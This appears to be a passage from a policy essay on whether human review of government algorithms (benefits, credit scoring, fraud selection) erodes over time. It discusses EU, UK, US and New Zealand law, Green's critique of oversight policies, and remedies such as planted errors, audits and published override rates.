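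Comparing long-term users with newcomers also helps show whether a ban or habit caused a drop in overrides. A ban affects both groups on the same day, while habit should affect long-term users more. If overrides drop in both groups at once, the cause could still be a software update rather than a ban.

Restoring the override would also help show how the ban affected Australian assessors. If Parliament restores it and they immediately start changing levels, the ban had probably been stopping them. If they rarely use it, they may agree with the algorithm, or they may have lost the habit of looking for its mistakes while they couldn't correct them. Testing assessors on cases with planted errors could help distinguish these explanations. Those who joined after November 2025 would be especially worth testing because they have never been able to change a level of ongoing home support.

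## Whether laws that require human review prevent the decline

A legal power to override software doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Laws on automated decisions mostly specify whether a person must take part and what she must be able to do. They rarely set a standard for how many errors she must catch, so an office can comply with them while its overrides decline.

### When a score counts as the decision

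Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would usually need the last exception. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police work.

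Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if human involvement is only token, as when an official clicks "accept" on every case. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An outsider can check the reviewer's authority in a staff manual, but needs records of her work to find out whether she reads the files.

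The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, the only company that knew how the score worked.

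This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing the decline in overrides. Under the court's reasoning, a public body's advisory tool could come to count as making automated decisions simply because officials stopped departing from its advice. The Polish job-centre clerks, who changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, would have been an obvious test case. But the court set no percentage at which advice becomes a decision, and a claimant would need override figures that agencies seldom publish. A government can also respond by passing a law that authorises the automation, without making officials more vigilant.

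### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and migration. Developers must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

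Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and in some of the studies Green reviewed, the bias persisted despite training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at every decision. They argue that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs. Their paper is mostly about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and much of the evidence they cite comes from programmers and other users rather than officials.

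The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on how much a person must contribute to an automated benefits decision.

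### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

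The new wording makes it clearer that a click isn't enough, but the Act also loosens the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, but stricter conditions apply if the decisions rely on especially sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must inform the person affected, let her comment, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

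An office whose review gradually becomes meaningless therefore doesn't usually have to stop using the tool. Instead, it takes on these extra duties, possibly without noticing. It would then rely on the person affected to ask for human review, although erosion can reduce such requests too.

### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by welfare recipients in New York City, the US Supreme Court held that the state had to give recipients notice with reasons and the option of a hearing before it ended their benefits. At the hearing, they could speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely on the evidence at the hearing and explain the result.

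The court in *Goldberg* thought written submissions were unrealistic for many recipients, who might not write well enough to make their case. The hearing therefore protects their ability to give evidence as well as their right to object. A recipient who asks for a hearing in time also keeps her money until she has had it, so she can afford to wait for a ruling. Parents in the British child benefit scheme, by contrast, lost their payments first and had to prove their eligibility afterwards.

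However, the ruling doesn't require anyone to scrutinise the original decision, and it doesn't help recipients who don't understand the notice or see no point in a hearing. The court also declined to extend the rule to disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, letting the government end them before a hearing.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned the Allegheny screening tool or risk scores in US criminal justice. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, while Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". The policies seldom cited evidence that such review works. Those that cited research on how people use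 algorithms usually included doubts, especially about people relying too much on the algorithms.

Most research, he argues, suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. He adds that legislatures often permit a tool they would otherwise consider too error-prone or too rigid because they are promised that a human will check it. If the check doesn't work, that promise has led them to accept a bad tool. Developers and agencies can then blame the reviewing official when something goes wrong.

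Green would still allow human review and some algorithms, but he would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would need evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works. Adding a reviewer wouldn't make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. The justification would be public, and the agency could start using the tool only after a democratic body had approved it.

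Under this proposal, officials could still pass a test before launch and become less watchful later. Most trials are too short to reveal a habit that takes years to form. Approval would have to expire, or at least depend on repeated testing.

### Review that catches some errors

One reply to Green is that human review can be useful even if it is unreliable. Screeners in Allegheny resisted faulty scores, and HMRC staff dropped one match in eight when they had payroll data to check. Removing reviewers because they miss many errors would let through the errors they now catch.

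Whether this answers Green depends on what would happen without the tool. In an invented example, officials working alone get 8 per cent of cases wrong and a tool gets 10 per cent wrong. If officials catch a third of the tool's errors without adding any of their own, 6.7 per cent of decisions are wrong, and the agency was right to adopt the tool. If they later catch only a tenth, the figure rises to 9 per cent, which is worse than officials working alone. Review has to catch at least a fifth of the errors to justify the tool in this case. Even when it catches fewer, keeping the tool and dropping the reviewers would be worse, because the error rate would rise to 10 per cent.

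A reviewer also gives the public someone who must answer for the decision. A claimant can ask the reviewer for her reasons, and a court can examine them. This is valuable only if she had the time and information to decide differently. In Indiana, the state employees who approved files assembled by contractors were formally responsible, but they often couldn't have known that a document was missing. An Australian aged-care delegate can answer for the entries but not for the level of care the algorithm derives from them. In such cases Green's worry about blame is justified, and the people who chose the tool should answer for it as well.

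### What might keep officials looking

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation is the most directly tested of the usual remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 participants an AI assistant and compared several ways of presenting its advice. Designs that made people think first, including one that asked for their own answer before the advice appeared, reduced reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least. This was a short online experiment, so it doesn't show whether officials would still form their own opinion first after a thousand cases, or would enter whatever they expected the software to recommend.

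Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings and the inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage refusals showed that audits can reveal errors nobody has challenged. Neither tested whether audits make reviewers more careful.

An audit of cases in which officials accepted the system's recommendation has to be large enough to detect a decline. Suppose 5 per cent of the accepted recommendations are wrong, and three years later 10 per cent are. Random samples of 200 would contain about 10 and 20 errors, a difference that could still be due to chance. Samples of 500 would contain about 25 and 50 errors, a difference that would be hard to explain by chance. Checking each sample of 500 would take 250 hours at 30 minutes a file.

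Planted errors are a good way to measure how often officials catch wrong recommendations, because a supervisor knows the right answer. Using them to keep officials alert is only a proposal, but a plausible one. An official who expects a wrong recommendation this week has a reason to look for it, though she might also learn to recognise the planted errors.

The case for requiring officials to give reasons when they agree is weaker, because they could paste a standard sentence into every file. Caseload limits are more promising, but trials that vary caseloads seem to be lacking. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people out of oversight work before their attention fades and having them practice to preserve their skills.

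Automatic review of adverse decisions would help people who never appeal. In the invented example above, an agency made 4,000 wrong decisions among 10,000 refusals and corrected 280 of them on appeal. If the agency reviewed every refusal and caught only a tenth of the errors, it would correct 400. The reviews would take 5,000 hours at 30 minutes each, and a reviewer with the same incomplete file might repeat the mistake. The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage may also make insurers more willing to correct their own decisions, though the evidence is only suggestive.

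Publishing override and appeal figures would let outsiders notice a decline and ask about it, which they can't do in Spain or Australia because the data are unpublished. Publication wouldn't correct any individual decision, and managers might respond to it by telling officials to override more. An agency should therefore publish its audit results alongside the override rate, so that readers don't mistake a rise in overrides of correct recommendations for better oversight.

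### New Zealand lets software stop a benefit

New Zealand has recently widened the range of benefit decisions that software can make with no official involved. Parliament passed the change under urgency on 29 May 2026. This meant skipping the select committee stage, at which the public can comment, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The bill received royal assent and became an Act on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

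The Act lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make "any decision" under "any specified provision" of the law. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026), Menéndez March of the opposition Green Party described this power as covering all benefit decisions. This description omits the limit to specified provisions, though the power is clearly broad. The minister, Louise Upston, promised in *Improving welfare system efficiency* (New Zealand Government, 2026) that the ministry would automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The ministry has said it won't use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (1News, 2026).

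The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), explains its plans for benefit reviews. Many benefits require a review at least once a year. If a client confirms that her details are unchanged, the software will usually continue the payment. If she doesn't reply in time, it suspends the payment, and the ministry cancels most benefits after eight weeks without a response. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) put this process into effect on 1 July for two benefits paid to people who look after children whose parents can't.

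Staff must look at some cases before the software can continue a payment, for example when someone has reported no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years. These checks mainly guard against paying too much. The plans include no equivalent check before the software suspends payments to someone who hasn't replied. Not replying is poor evidence that someone is no longer eligible, because they may be in hospital or have moved house. The ministry must normally give 20 working days' notice, and people can respond online, by phone or by post.

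The Act does have safeguards. The ministry must follow a standard for automated decisions, which requires substantial human involvement if it can't remove or sufficiently reduce an unintended bias. In its notice *Modernising our processes* (2026), Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, promises to tell people when software has made a decision about them and to have a person carry out any review they request, case by case. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power to automate.

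New Zealand's process broadly resembles Green's, since a published justification is followed by a vote. But the only testing listed in the disclosure statement is high-level business analysis, risk analysis and process modelling, none of which measures how many eligible people will lose payments. Parliament also voted too quickly to provide much scrutiny.

In August 2026, problems came to light with the annual reviews that a 2025 law had introduced. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026) reports that the ministry wrongly suspended some payments because staff couldn't keep up with the paperwork. Thousands of pensioners and veterans also missed a winter energy payment because the law had failed to protect it from suspension, a flaw that a program working correctly would have applied to everyone.

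*Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (Public Service Association, 2026) argues that job cuts have left too few people to monitor automated decisions. The association is the union for the ministry's staff and has an interest in preventing cuts, but the backlog gives its warning some support. The ministry expects automation to free staff for "high-value activities, such as employment conversations". If all the saved time goes into those conversations, none will be left for checking suspensions.

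The Act permits decisions without an official, so any resulting fall in overrides is not an erosion of human review. Reviews on request will reveal only some of the errors. The ministry could publish the number of automatic suspensions and the share in which the person turned out to be eligible, including people who phoned to restart their payments without requesting a review.

### The UK keeps staff in charge of the decision, but not always the selection

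The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to check in Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says a member of staff will always decide what happens to the claim.

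In October 2026, the department told an MP that it doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, since these reviews check whether payments are correct and needn't lead to a fraud investigation. The MP had also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristics, such as age or disability, but the answer contained none.

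The human decision comes too late to prevent a needless review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They expect the scheme to reach millions in the coming years. An official can close a case after finding nothing wrong, but by then the claimant has already spent weeks gathering documents. Closing the case also isn't an override if the model recommends only a review and not an outcome.

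Even careful staff can't correct an unfair selection of people for review. Suppose two groks each contain 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom get the wrong payment. A model selects 100 people from the first group and 200 from the second, and within each group it finds errors no better than random selection would. Staff who make no mistakes will find about 10 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. If developers train the next model on those counts without allowing for the number of reviews, it will rate the second group as twice as risky.

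The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has reason to check whether its fraud-detection algorithms treat some groups unfairly. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces the department's use of these algorithms to a program for Universal Credit advance payments that began in 2021 and is still running. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 of a machine-learning system for vetting Universal Credit payments. The assessment found statistically significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These differences don't prove unfairness, because error rates may differ between groups, but staff who review cases after referral can't determine whether the differences are unfair.

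The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria secret so that people can't evade them, and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. It could judge performance without revealing the criteria by having staff also review a random sample of claims, without telling them how each case was chosen. The random cases would show how common errors are in each group and whether staff treat a claim more suspiciously when they know that the model picked it.
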